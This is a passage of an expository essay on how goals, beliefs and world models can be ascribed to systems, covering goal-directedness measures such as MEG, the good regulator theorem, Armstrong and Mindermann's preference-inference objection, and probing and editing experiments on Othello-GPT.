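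Suppose the triangle moves right 20 times along an open corridor, and that moving right is the only best move towards the red balloon and never a best move towards the others. The agent hypotheses give this a probability of about $1/84$, which is $1/4$ for the choice of the red balloon times $1/21$ for 20 best moves in a row. The device hypotheses need only one context, but they don't specify in advance which action goes with it, so they give the sequence a probability of $1/1{,}771$. The odds are therefore about 21 to 1 that the triangle is an agent.

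The table shows the results for five of the paths that Orseau and colleagues tested. Each score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the hypotheses gave to the path, so lower is better.

| Behaviour | Device score | Agent score | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
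| Takes 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

A difference of 6.85, as in the second row, means odds of about 940 to 1. The third row shows that an agent can be quite inefficient and still be classed as an agent. The random walk got a 92% probability of being a device, but this means little because assigning each move a probability of one quarter would have scored 138.6, better than either kind of explanation.

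The verdict depends on which hypotheses the observer considers. In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned and went to a different one. Agents with a fixed goal scored 92.1 on this path, much worse than the devices' 64.5 (lower is better). When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals occasionally, the score fell to 30.3, so the observer would conclude that the triangle was almost certainly an agent.

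An observer could consider every computable device instead of choosing among them, giving shorter programs more weight. But the distinction between agents and devices then begins to disappear, because a planner together with a goal is itself a program. Describing an agent as a device therefore lengthens the description by at most the fixed length of the planner. Orseau and colleagues point out that penalising slow programs weakens this equivalence. An observer with unlimited computing power, like Dennett's Martians, has little need for the intentional stance.

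### Goal-directedness as a gain in prediction

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure goal-directedness as a matter of degree. They ask how much better an observer can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a certain utility function than by guessing uniformly. They don't assume that the system pursues it well. For each level of success, they take the policy that reaches this level and is otherwise as random as possible. In a single decision with utility $U(s,a)$, these policies have the form

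$$\pi_\beta(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta U(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta U(s,a')}}.$$

The number $\beta$ stands for competence. At $\beta = 0$ the choice is random, and as $\beta$ grows the best action becomes nearly certain. The measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* or MEG, uses whichever $\beta$ predicts the actual policy $\pi$ best. With $|A|$ actions available at each step,

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_t \left(\ln \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \ln \tfrac{1}{|A|}\right)\right].$$

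For example, a mouse can smell whether some cheese is to its left or its right, and goes towards it 90% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth $-1$. The best prediction is the policy that also goes towards the cheese 90% of the time, which has $\beta = \ln 3 \approx 1.1$. The gain over guessing is

$$0.9 \ln 0.9 + 0.1 \ln 0.1 - \ln 0.5 = -0.325 + 0.693 = 0.368 \text{ nats}.$$

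A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.693, the maximum for one choice between two actions, and one that chooses at random scores 0. Scores from separate decisions add up, so ten choices by the 90% mouse give about 3.7 nats. The observations would then typically be about 40 times as probable under the cheese hypothesis as under random movement.

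Rescaling the utility function doesn't change the score, and the score is zero for anything the system can't affect. An observer who doesn't know the utility function can take the highest score over a class of utility functions.

MEG is more generous than the test of Orseau and colleagues because it compares a policy with random behaviour, not with the best mechanical description. For decision problems like those in the grid tests, MacDermott and colleagues' formulas imply that any policy with a higher expected utility than random moves gets a positive score. A program that follows the left-hand wall and reaches the exit more often than random moves do would therefore count as somewhat directed at the exit. A policy that does worse than random also gets a positive score, because $\beta$ can be negative. A mouse that avoids the cheese 90% of the time scores 0.368 too. MacDermott and colleagues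 suggest that one could put a minus sign on the scores of such policies.

The choice of variables matters even more. If the utility function can depend on the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because the observer can always say that the system wanted to do exactly what it did. Measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would therefore mean little. A system can also score low because the observer left out the variables that its goal concerns.

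MEG can also give a higher score to a goal that is narrower than the true one. MacDermott and colleagues computed optimal policies for a small grid world in which they enlarged the target area from one square to four. The score for the true goal fell, since more policies do well when the target is larger. The score for the best-fitting utility function stayed higher, because each policy went to the nearest target square and so behaved as if that square were its only goal. They also prove that if some intermediate variables carry all of a system's influence on a later outcome, the system scores at least as high for those variables as for the outcome. A system directed at next week's state of the world will therefore score at least as high for tomorrow's state.

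Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, think that such problems rule out any objective measure. They ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese or any cheese, and whether it wants to eat it now or just to have it. The answers make a difference only in situations the mouse may never meet. They conclude that the measure shows how well a model fits a system, not a property of the system alone. The results for the enlarged target support this conclusion.

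Some of their other examples are less convincing. If there is no cheese, or if every move leads to the same place, then random behaviour is also optimal, and Rajcic and Søgaard argue that an observer can't distinguish a mouse with the goal from one without it. But MEG is zero in both cases, which seems the right score when the behaviour provides no evidence. Their argument about incompetence is better, since a mouse may want cheese that it can't find. They describe a method by Everitt and colleagues that measures what an agent can do, then compares its behaviour with the best that those abilities allow.

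### Beliefs ascribed to a regulator

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) examines when an observer can consistently ascribe beliefs to a system. In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby claimed that nothing can regulate a system well without being a model of it. Their proof covered only regulators without unnecessary complexity, and by "model" they meant roughly something that behaves like a simplified copy of the system. Virgo and colleagues prove a version of the claim for all good regulators by redefining "model".

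The agent's internal state $x$ determines its action $r(x)$. The environment, in state $y$, responds with a new state and a sensor value $s$, and the agent's state then changes to $u(x,s)$. All of this is deterministic. The observer chooses a set $G$ of acceptable combinations $(x,y)$. The agent is a good regulator if $G$ contains a non-empty set $R$ that the combined system never leaves once it enters.

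A belief here is a set of environment states that the agent regards as possible. The observer ascribes to each internal state the belief

$$\psi(x) = \{\,y : (x,y) \in R\,\}.$$

Beliefs also have to change in a sensible way. An agent that starts with the belief $B$, does $a$ and senses $s$ can rule out every state that could not have followed. If $\text{update}(B,a,s)$ is the set of states that remain, the condition is

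$$\text{update}(\psi(x), r(x), s) \subseteq \psi(u(x,s)).$$

The new belief must include every remaining state, but it may include others too, so the agent may forget. Virgo and colleagues prove that $\psi$ meets this condition exactly when the system can't leave $R$. An observer can therefore interpret any good regulator as having beliefs about its environment, updating them correctly, and acting so that, according to those beliefs, the goal $G$ stays satisfied.

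For example, suppose a room warms by one degree per step when its heater is on and cools by one degree per step when the heater is off. A thermostat switches the heater off at 21 degrees and on at 19, and changes nothing at 20. The room then cycles through 19, 20, 21 and 20 degrees. An observer can ascribe to the "on" state the belief that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees, and to the "off" state the belief that it is at 20 or 21. While the heater is on, the next temperature must be 20 or 21. A reading of 21 rules out 20 and switches the heater off. The new belief, "20 or 21", includes the correct temperature, but the thermostat's state does not record which of the two it was.

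The theorem applies even to a doorstop, which keeps a door open without sensing or doing anything. A doorstop has only one internal state, so the belief ascribed to it never changes. Virgo and colleagues call this model trivial and don't think it needs to be taken seriously. At the other extreme, a detective's beliefs change with every clue. Virgo and colleagues don't yet have a measure of how trivial a model is, so the theorem can't be used to distinguish interesting regulators from trivial ones like the doorstop.

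The observer also has to choose where the agent ends and the environment begins, what the agent's goal is, and which set $R$ to use. Different sets give different beliefs. If the agent would regulate successfully in several environments, the observer can ascribe a model of any of them. Virgo and colleagues accept that the model belongs to the observer as much as to the system, but they say the choice isn't arbitrary, because the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real in Dennett's sense.

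### One policy, many pairs of goal and planner

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives the main objection to all such ascriptions. In its terminology, a *planner* is anything that turns a reward function into a policy. A planner $p$ and a reward function $R$ explain a policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. If planners can be irrational, any reward function can explain any policy when paired with a suitable planner.

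The natural reply is that an observer should prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces an object. They then consider three strange explanations of a policy $\pi$:

- The system wants nothing, and its planner returns $\pi$ whatever the reward is.
- The system gets a reward for doing at each step exactly what $\pi$ does, and its planner always takes the largest immediate reward.
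- The system gets a penalty for doing what $\pi$ does, and its planner always takes the smallest immediate reward.

These three pairs are all about as simple as any explanation can be. Given any planner and reward function that explain $\pi$, a program can run the planner to obtain the policy, then convert the policy into any one of the pairs with a few more lines of code. In any reasonable programming language, each pair is therefore longer than the simplest explanation by at most a small constant.

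A fourth pair reverses the sensible explanation. If $p(R) = \pi$, then a planner that aims for the opposite of whatever reward it is given, combined with the reward $-R$, also yields $\pi$ and is almost as simple as the sensible pair. So the maze program may have the goal of reaching the exit and plan well, or it may have the goal of avoiding the exit and plan as badly as possible.

This matters to anyone who wants to help the system achieve its goals. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever a helper does, there is some reward function under which the helper's shortfall from the best result is at least half the worst possible shortfall. Observing the system can't rule out that reward function.

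Armstrong and Mindermann also think that the sensible explanation of human behaviour is much more complex than the strange ones. To say what people want, it would have to specify every bias, including how strongly irrelevant numbers affect what they will pay for wine or chocolate. This is a conjecture, based on the evidence that human judgements about rationality vary and that nobody has found a simple theory. Their proofs establish only the weaker claim that simplicity can't pick out the sensible explanation.

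Despite the objection, an observer can still truly say that the maze program's policy is easy to describe as a search for the exit. The shortest description of the policy is probably a search routine with the exit as its target. The alternative explanation, a planner that ignores its reward, has to include the same routine and target, and only relabels them as part of the planner. But simplicity doesn't settle whether to call the exit the program's goal.

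### Replies to the objection

Observing the system in more environments helps to choose between goals when the planner is known, but may not when it is unknown. Mini and colleagues could separate "go to the cheese" from "go to the top right" by moving the cheese. Dennett argues, using the thermostat as an example, that the more richly a system is connected to the world, the fewer interpretations fit it. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that a large enough range of environments can settle what an optimal agent wants, apart from differences that don't affect its preferences. But if the planner may not be optimal, a program that wants the exit and plans well behaves exactly the same in every maze as one that wants to avoid the exit and plans against its own goal, so testing more mazes can't distinguish them.

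Another reply is to make assumptions about the planner. The formal measures already do this, which is why they give definite answers. Orseau and colleagues consider only agents that make a best move with a fixed probability, and MacDermott and colleagues consider only the policies $\pi_\beta$. Both also rule out the strange rewards, the former by allowing only four goals and the latter by excluding the system's own actions. Armstrong and Mindermann recommend assumptions of this kind and call them *normative*, because observation alone can't justify them. They infer that people must share many such assumptions, since people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational.

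One suggestion is to infer an agent's goal from the algorithm that produces its behaviour. Suppose Alice is playing poker with a very strong hand, but Bob is acting as if his is even stronger, and she stays in. She may want to win his money and be calculating from the cards that she probably will, or she may want to flatter him by losing and be inferring from his behaviour that his hand is better. Her choice is the same in both cases, but her algorithm is different. Telling the two algorithms apart still requires an assumption about what their variables stand for.

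Wentworth answers the charge of subjectivity by arguing that observers converge on the same categories because the world has structure that is useful to recognise for many purposes. People with very different aims all treat an orange as one object, since it holds together and they can carry and eat it. If agents are like oranges in this respect, an observer may supply the description in terms of goals, but facts about the world make it the best description. Disagreement about which things are agents wouldn't refute this, since people once disagreed about what heat was, and it turned out to be objective.

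Armstrong and Mindermann explain agreement between people by their shared assumptions, whereas Wentworth explains it by the structure of what they observe. Observers with a very different psychology, such as learning systems that had never seen human descriptions of behaviour, could help decide between the two. If they independently divided behaviour into the same goals and planners, shared human assumptions could not be the reason. To meet the objection in full, Wentworth's argument also needs the sensible division to be more useful than the strange ones, even though they all predict the same policy. It could be, because the explanations predict different results if someone improves the planner and leaves the goal alone. A program that wants to reach the exit would still go there, but one that wants to avoid it would start to stay away.

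## Contained as readable from internal states and used by them

The mapping program and the lookup table have the same policy, so they can't be distinguished by the extraction theorems or the intentional stance. Distinguishing them requires examining their internal states. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg propose that a network contains a world model if a simple function can read the state of the world from the network's activations. They add conditions to exclude trivial cases, including one that requires the rest of the network to use what the function reads.

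### Two routes from the world to the model

The definition begins with a world $W$, an observation function $\alpha$ that turns the state of the world into data in a space $X$, and a network $f$ that turns data into outputs in a space $Y$. The observer picks an intermediate point in the network, such as one layer, and $Z$ is the space of possible activations there. This splits the network into $f = f_2 \circ f_1$, where $f_1$ computes the activations from the data and $f_2$ computes the output from the activations.

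A world model is then a space $M$ with two functions. The function $\varphi_1$ simplifies the world into $M$, and $g$ reads a point of $M$ from the activations. They must satisfy

$$\varphi_1 = g \circ f_1 \circ \alpha.$$

In the maze example, $W$ is the actual maze, including the colour of its walls and the dust on its floor, and $M$ is a floor plan with the program's position marked. There are two ways to get from the maze to the plan. Someone who can see the maze can draw the plan directly, which is $\varphi_1$. Alternatively, the sensor records data, the network computes its activations from the data, and the observer applies $g$ to the activations. The diagram of these functions *commutes* if both ways always give the same plan.

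Without restrictions on $g$ and $\varphi_1$ this would mean nothing. An observer could choose any $g$ at all and define $\varphi_1$ as $g \circ f_1 \circ \alpha$, and the diagram would commute for every network. Fixing $\varphi_1$ as the floor plan doesn't remove the problem. A program that merely stored its sensor readings would count as containing a plan if $g$ included a routine for drawing one. This would show only that the readings determine the plan and that the program hasn't lost them.

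Li, Viégas and Wattenberg therefore require both functions to come from classes of simple functions chosen in advance. Usually $g$ is a linear function, which makes it a linear probe. The world often has no mathematical description, so for $\varphi_1$ they also accept functions that a person can understand, such as a human labeller's judgement.

Even a linear probe can be too powerful if there are enough activations. Suppose the lookup table's internal state is a list of 2,097,150 numbers, one for each row, with a 1 in the current history's row and 0 everywhere else. A linear probe can assign a separate floor plan to each row, so it can read the plan perfectly from a table that contains no map. But fitting the probe to some rows gives no information about the others, so it will fail on histories it wasn't fitted to.

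Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suggest a control that also detects the table. The observer replaces $f_1$ with a random function into the same space and checks whether a simple function can still recover the plan. With as many activations as histories, it almost always can, so success with the real $f_1$ is no evidence that $f_1$ does anything interesting. They adapt this idea from John Hewitt and Percy Liang's 2019 "control tasks", which assign random labels to words and fit the same kind of probe to them. A probe that can learn random labels may also have learned the real ones by itself.

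### Learned and emergent models

A world model is *learned* if no comparably simple function $h$ computes it directly from the input, meaning that no such $h$ satisfies $h = g \circ f_1$. This excludes a network that receives a floor plan as input and passes it along.

Data can also contain a model in less obvious ways. Networks that turn words into lists of numbers produce directions that correspond to gender, or to the relation between a country and its capital. Simple counts of which words occur near each other already have roughly the same linear structure, so these directions may come from the data. The same doubt applies to larger networks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes can read the coordinates of cities and the dates of historical figures from the language model Llama-2, but Li, Viégas and Wattenberg say more work is needed to show that the network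 learned this world model in their sense.

Their other example is a theorem that Floris Takens published in 1980. Suppose a system's state consists of $n$ numbers that change over time by a smooth rule, and an instrument records one quantity at each step. Under mild conditions, $2n+1$ successive readings determine the state, and the possible sequences of that length form a smoothly distorted copy of the system's state space. For a swinging pendulum, whose state is an angle and a speed, five readings of one quantity are normally enough. A network that predicts the next reading might have activations that mirror the pendulum's full state, but a list of the last five readings also mirrors it.

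Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, turns this condition into a measurement. The *floor* is how well a chosen set of simple inputs predicts the property, and the *ceiling* is how well the full input can predict it. A probe's score counts as a fraction of the distance between them:

$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

Garg trained networks to combine the results of several studies, then changed the data so that less information was available. The probe's score for one quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and $U$ rose slightly, from 0.78 to 0.82. Raw probe scores from different data are hard to compare because a lower score can reflect less available information rather than a worse representation.

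Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call a model *emergent* if no simple function can compute it from the output either. A network trained to label reviews as positive or negative doesn't meet this condition when its activations represent the reviewer's mood, because the task forces them to. This meaning differs from another common one in machine learning, where "emergent" describes abilities that appear suddenly during training.

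### A map that nothing reads

These conditions don't yet connect the model with what the network does. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg describe a network whose activations have two parts, $Z = Z_1 \oplus Z_2$. The world model is in $Z_1$, but $f_2$ depends only on $Z_2$.

A hybrid of the two maze programs would draw a grid in $Z_1$, as the mapping program does, and keep the current row of the lookup table in $Z_2$, but take every move from the table. A probe could read the floor plan perfectly from $Z_1$. The plan would even predict every move, because the table's maker filled in the table by searching such plans. Yet deleting the grid would not change any of the program's moves.

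To exclude this, a *causal* world model must determine some aspect of the output. If $q$ extracts that aspect, there must be a function $\varphi_2$ such that

$$q \circ f_2 = \varphi_2 \circ g,$$

and the aspect must vary between inputs. In the hybrid, the left side depends only on $Z_2$ and the right side only on $Z_1$. If the equation holds for every combination of the two, both sides are constant, which the definition forbids. But on ordinary histories the two parts always agree, and the equation holds. The observer has to create a combination that no maze would produce, for example by erasing a wall from the grid and leaving the row number alone. This is why the condition calls for interventions and not just more observations.

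A world model is *causally complete* if it determines the system's whole output. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg think this may be possible for networks trained on small artificial tasks, such as addition on a clock face, but unlikely for a system like ChatGPT. For general-purpose systems they expect at most a *local* world model, which satisfies the conditions only for some states of the world. Their example is a language model that other researchers tuned on short descriptions of actions in a restricted setting. Its activations carried information about the resulting situation, but nobody had shown that this information affected the output when the text was about something else.

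The *sentiment neuron* is the easiest example of the conditions to follow. In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews and found that one neuron's activation predicted whether a review was positive or negative as well as the best existing methods did. Here the world includes the reviewers and their feelings, $\varphi_1$ is a person's judgement of the review, and $g$ just reads the value of that neuron.

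This model is emergent, since the output is only the next character. Whether it is learned depends on what it is compared with, because no single character of the input reveals the reviewer's mood, but a weighted count of words like "excellent" and "broken" would partly reveal it. The model is causal, because holding the neuron at one value made the network write negative text and holding it at another produced positive text. It isn't complete, since mood doesn't determine the next character. A later paper questioned how much the neuron contributes to the network's predictions, but Li, Viégas and Wattenberg consider its results unclear.

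### Othello-GPT

The best-known test case is a network that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap one or more opposing discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc's colour therefore depends on the moves made since someone placed it.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received each game only as a list of square names, such as "C5", without a board or the rules. Its most probable next move was illegal in 0.01% of cases, against 93.29% before training. To check whether it had memorised games, they trained another copy on data with no games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. This copy's error rate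 on ordinary test games was 0.02%.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the network's internal states. Linear probes misclassified at least 20.4% of squares, not much better than the roughly 27% for a network with random weights. Probes with one hidden layer misclassified only 1.7%. This raised the worry that a nonlinear probe might be computing the board state itself instead of reading it from the network. The same kind of probe misclassified about 26.2% of squares when trained on a random network, which partly answers that worry.

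Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, gave a better answer. They asked whether each disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Linear probes for this distinction classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, while those for black and white classified at most 75.0% correctly.

The earlier linear probes failed because they were trained to predict colour, not because the information was missing. Let $m = 1$ if a disc is mine and $m = -1$ if it is yours, and let $p = 1$ when Black is to move and $p = -1$ when White is. The disc is black when $mp = 1$ and white when $mp = -1$. A linear function can add $m$ and $p$ but can't multiply them, so it can't compute colour even if both numbers are easy to read.

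Part of the board representation fails the "learned" condition. Discs never leave the board, so whether a square is occupied is a linear function of the list of moves, as Li, Hopkins and colleagues acknowledged. The evidence for a learned model therefore has to come from the discs' colours. According to Garg, the placement of discs alone allows an accuracy of 0.768 when the labels are black, white and empty, more than the linear probe's 0.745. When the labels are mine, yours and empty, the same baseline is 0.808 and the probe reaches 0.986. The moves determine the board completely, so the maximum is 1, and the probe closes about 93% of the gap between 0.808 and 1. The model also seems to be emergent, because many different boards have the same legal moves and a list of those moves therefore doesn't reveal the whole board.

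### Editing the board

To test whether the network uses the board, Li, Hopkins and colleagues changed its activations until the probe's output for one square changed, for example from white to black. They then took the network's $N$ most probable moves, where $N$ is the number of legal moves on the edited board, and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out.

| Edit | Errors without the edit | Errors with it |
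|---|---|---|
| Change one disc, reachable positions (Li, Hopkins and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Change one disc, unreachable positions (Li, Hopkins and colleagues) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Change one disc by adding a vector (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erase one disc by adding a vector (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The second row matters most because no legal game leads to its positions, so the network can't have learned which moves follow them. The activations also lie outside the range that real inputs produce, which is where the hybrid maze program would fail. Nanda and colleagues use much simpler edits, which add a fixed multiple of the probe's own direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty", so their success suggests that later layers read the board in much the same way as the probe. These counts are informative only if the edit changes which moves are legal, which *Tensor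 Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) explicitly requires of its own edits.

The experiments don't quite match the definition, which splits the network at one point. Li, Hopkins and colleagues got their best results by editing the activations for the latest move in five successive layers. After an edit to only one layer, later layers can still get the original board from the unedited activations, and they sometimes restore the edited square. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg interpret the procedure as several interventions, each at its own split. They add that editing the activations for all the moves at a single layer might work just as well, if someone found a way to do it. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that the linear board representation affects the next move only at certain layers, and that the network appears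 to develop and use it about halfway through.

### Heuristics beside the board

Nanda and colleagues tested whether OthelloGPT works out the legal moves from a finished board by comparing the earliest layer at which the whole board was correct with the earliest layer at which the legal moves were. From about move 30 onwards, the moves were often correct first, and increasingly so towards the end of the game, so the network can't be working out those moves from the finished board. These cases are exceptions to the usual account, given in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) as a summary of earlier work, that the network updates its board and then works out the legal moves from it.

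The network's board representation still affects its predictions late in the game, when most empty squares are legal moves and a rough rule about the neighbouring discs may be enough to find them. When Nanda and colleagues edited the representation in positions from the second half of games, the average number of errors fell from 1.99 to 0.11. They suggest that the network has several ways of finding legal moves, or that it computes a rough answer in early layers and corrects it in later ones. In either case, the board representation is a causal model but does not fully explain the predictions.

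The network may also use heuristics to compute the board. Later reverse-engineering found evidence that it works out the colours with many independent rules, each for a small part of the board, but couldn't rule out that it also uses a single compact procedure. This is compatible with the definition, which doesn't restrict how $f_1$ arrives at the model, but it counts against the stronger idea that a network with a readable board must have understood the game in a unified way.

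Li, Viégas and Wattenberg accept such mixtures. They require only a good approximation, because real networks never satisfy their equations exactly, and they regard an approximate match as evidence for a model that partly explains the behaviour. They don't say how good the approximation must be. If errors on different squares were independent, the probe with an error rate of 1.7% per square would get all 64 right only a third of the time. At 0.4% it would do so 77% of the time. Errors probably occur together, which would make fully correct boards more common at both error rates.

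Li, Hopkins and colleagues could read the board from a network trained on about 140,000 games between expert players with an error of 9.4% per square, far better than from a randomly initialized network. But Vafa and colleagues found that a network trained on such games sometimes accepts a move after one opening and rejects it after another that leads to the same board. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) point out in *From States to Dynamics* that it also produces mostly invalid games when even a small fraction of its moves are replaced with other legal ones. The network trained on random games doesn't have this problem. The board can therefore be readable to a fair approximation from a network that behaves in ways no player with an accurate board would.

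Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, wanted evidence that didn't depend on probes. They trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and looked for linear maps between the models' activations. Similarity reached 99% in some cases, which they consider much stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier work. It is good evidence that the result isn't limited to one network. But they compared the final layers, which produce the next move. Networks that receive the same games and give nearly the same answers may have similar final layers for that reason alone, and the "emergent" condition is meant to exclude such cases. The models also did worse when asked for two moves at once. With the full set of random games, fewer than 0.1% of single moves were illegal, but the error rate for two moves was between 2.8% and 6.2%.

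### When a preference for simplicity is enough

The Othello experiments show that training can produce a world model, not why it would. Zhang, Chen and Chen address this in *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*. They assume that hidden variables $z$ generate the data through an invertible function, $x = \psi(z)$. A representation $\Phi$ learns the world model if

$$\Phi(x) = T(z)$$

for every possible $z$, where $T$ belongs to some class of simple transformations. This is more demanding than $\varphi_1 = g \circ f_1 \circ \alpha$ in one way, since $\Phi$ has to recover all the hidden variables, while $M$ may describe any part of the world.

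Good performance can't guarantee such a recovery. In the Othello example, the pair $m$ and $p$ carries the same information as the pair $c$ and $p$, where $c = mp$ is the disc's colour, so a network can solve the same tasks with either pair. Zhang and colleagues therefore assume that training is biased towards simple solutions. They treat all variables as $+1$ or $-1$, so that every function is a unique weighted sum of products of its inputs, and they define a function's *degree* as the number of inputs in its longest product. "Is this disc mine?" has degree 1 for a network that represents $m$, but degree 2 for one that represents $c$ and $p$, because $m = cp$. They measure a solution's complexity as the degree of the representation plus the degrees of the functions that use it.

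They prove the following:

- For a single task, going through a representation is never cheaper than computing the answer directly from the data.
- For many tasks, a shared representation can be cheaper, if it simplifies enough of them.
- If the tasks are a uniformly random sample of all possible ones, every representation that preserves the information costs the same on average, because each makes some tasks easier and others harder.
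- If tasks that are simple functions of the hidden variables get extra weight, then as the number of tasks grows without limit, the cheapest representation consists of the hidden variables themselves, apart from their order and signs.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to Othello-GPT, because it assumes that training finds the simplest solution to an unlimited number of tasks. But its measure of simplicity may explain why the network represents discs as "mine" and "yours" rather than black and white. A move that traps two discs depends on three occupied squares in a row (yours, yours, mine), so the condition is a product of three variables. In terms of black and white, the condition also depends on whose turn it is, so the product has four variables.

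The result requires the extra weight to include some tasks of degree 1, in which hidden variables are outputs. A model that is simply readable from the output isn't emergent in the sense of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, but Zhang and colleagues conjecture that many settings don't need these tasks. The result also depends on the network's architecture. If the network's components make different functions easy for it to compute, the simplest representation for the network can be a complicated transformation of the true variables, and a linear probe might then fail to detect those variables.

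### Who decides what is simple?

A failed probe is weak evidence that a model is absent. Linear probes for Othello failed in 2022 but reached near-perfect accuracy in 2023, although the network's weights were the same. Nanda and colleagues warn against projecting human preconceptions, since black and white are natural categories for someone looking at a board but not for a network that has to move for both sides.

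They also give an example in which the natural category isn't clear. Suppose a network that computes gravitational forces has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. Whether the same neuron counts as a linear representation depends on whether the relevant quantity is distance or squared distance, which is what appears in Newton's law. If it is distance, the representation is nonlinear, and an observer who allows only linear functions must say that the network doesn't contain distance.

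The requirement that $\varphi_1$ be interpretable by people raises a similar problem. A network might model its surroundings with variables no one has thought of, and it would satisfy the definition only once someone understood them. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg concede that this class of functions is vague. Interventions reduce the arbitrariness, because a badly chosen $M$ will usually give wrong predictions about the effects of an edit. They can't remove it, because the observer also chooses which aspect of the output to predict.

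### Positions and moves

The definition covers only the state of the world, so a network can satisfy every condition for the icy maze without representing what a move does there. The evidence from Othello is less complete for the effects of moves than for the board.

Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes can also read which discs the latest move flipped. When they removed this signal for one disc, the network's predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal if that disc hadn't flipped. The average number of errors fell from 1.69 to 0.49, a clear effect, but weaker than that of editing the represented board directly. The signal concerns a move already made, while a model of the dynamics in the planning sense would also represent the boards that would result from moves the player is still considering. Predicting which of those moves are legal doesn't require representing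 the resulting boards.

Cao and colleagues tested whether the network's activations carry information about the rules by giving it games that contained an illegal move. Linear probes could distinguish these moves from legal ones and could also distinguish three kinds of violation: playing on an occupied square, trapping no discs and moving out of turn. A simpler signal, based on how far the activations shift from one move to the next, ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. So information about the rules can be read from the activations, but Cao and colleagues leave it to future work to test by intervention whether the network uses it.

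## Contained as information that must pass through memory

Suppose the maze program finds a corridor blocked and, ten moves later, has to choose between that corridor and a longer route. Its choice can depend on what it saw only if that information was stored somewhere in the meantime. We can therefore ask what a system's memory must hold for the system to act well, without first looking inside the system. On this view, a world model is whatever a system with limited capacity has to retain about its surroundings. It can cover the state, the dynamics or both, depending on what the system's tasks require.

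### Every good regulator

The idea goes back to *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970), which set out to prove the claim in its title. Conant and Ashby thought the theorem would give the study of the brain a theoretical basis, since a brain regulates its owner's surroundings so that its owner survives. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) reports that the paper has been cited over 1,700 times and that people still debate whether it shows what it claims.

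The theorem has three variables. $S$ is an event in the system, such as a hot day, $R$ is the regulator's response, and the two together determine an outcome $Z$, such as the temperature of a room. A regulator is a set of probabilities $p(R \mid S)$. It is optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcome as low as possible, where

$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log_2 p(z).$$

Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same, and it rises as the outcome becomes harder to predict.

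Suppose that on hot days a regulator sometimes opens a window and sometimes runs the air conditioner, and that these lead to different temperatures. By shifting some probability from one response to the other, it could make the more common temperature even more common, which would lower the entropy, so the regulator isn't optimal. An optimal regulator can still alternate between two responses that have the same result, but Conant and Ashby call this unnecessarily complex. If the regulator always responds to the same event in the same way, its response is a function of the event, $R = h(S)$. They call such a regulator a model because its actions are "the system's actions as seen through a mapping".

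Conant and Ashby prove that a regulator gains nothing by acting at random. By their definition, any fixed rule for responding to events is a model of those events, even a rule that ignores them. A heater jammed on full follows such a rule, and it would count as a successful regulator if it kept the room at 40 degrees in all weathers, because entropy measures how much the temperature varies, not whether it is comfortable. Conant and Ashby also discuss regulation as keeping outcomes within a "good" set, but their proof uses entropy.

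In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), Wentworth says that the original paper's title and summary may be the most misleading he has seen on a mathematics paper. He points out that the proof lets the regulator's response depend directly on $S$, as if the regulator always had access to the system's state. A regulator that copied $S$ would then count as a model of the system.

His first repair gives the regulator an observation $x$ instead, and has it choose the action with the highest expected utility. The *posterior* $P(S \mid x)$ gives the probability of each possible state once the regulator has seen $x$. If two observations lead to the same posterior, the regulator faces the same decision problem in both cases, and the simplest optimal regulator responds in the same way. It therefore behaves as if it worked out the posterior, discarded the observation and then decided.

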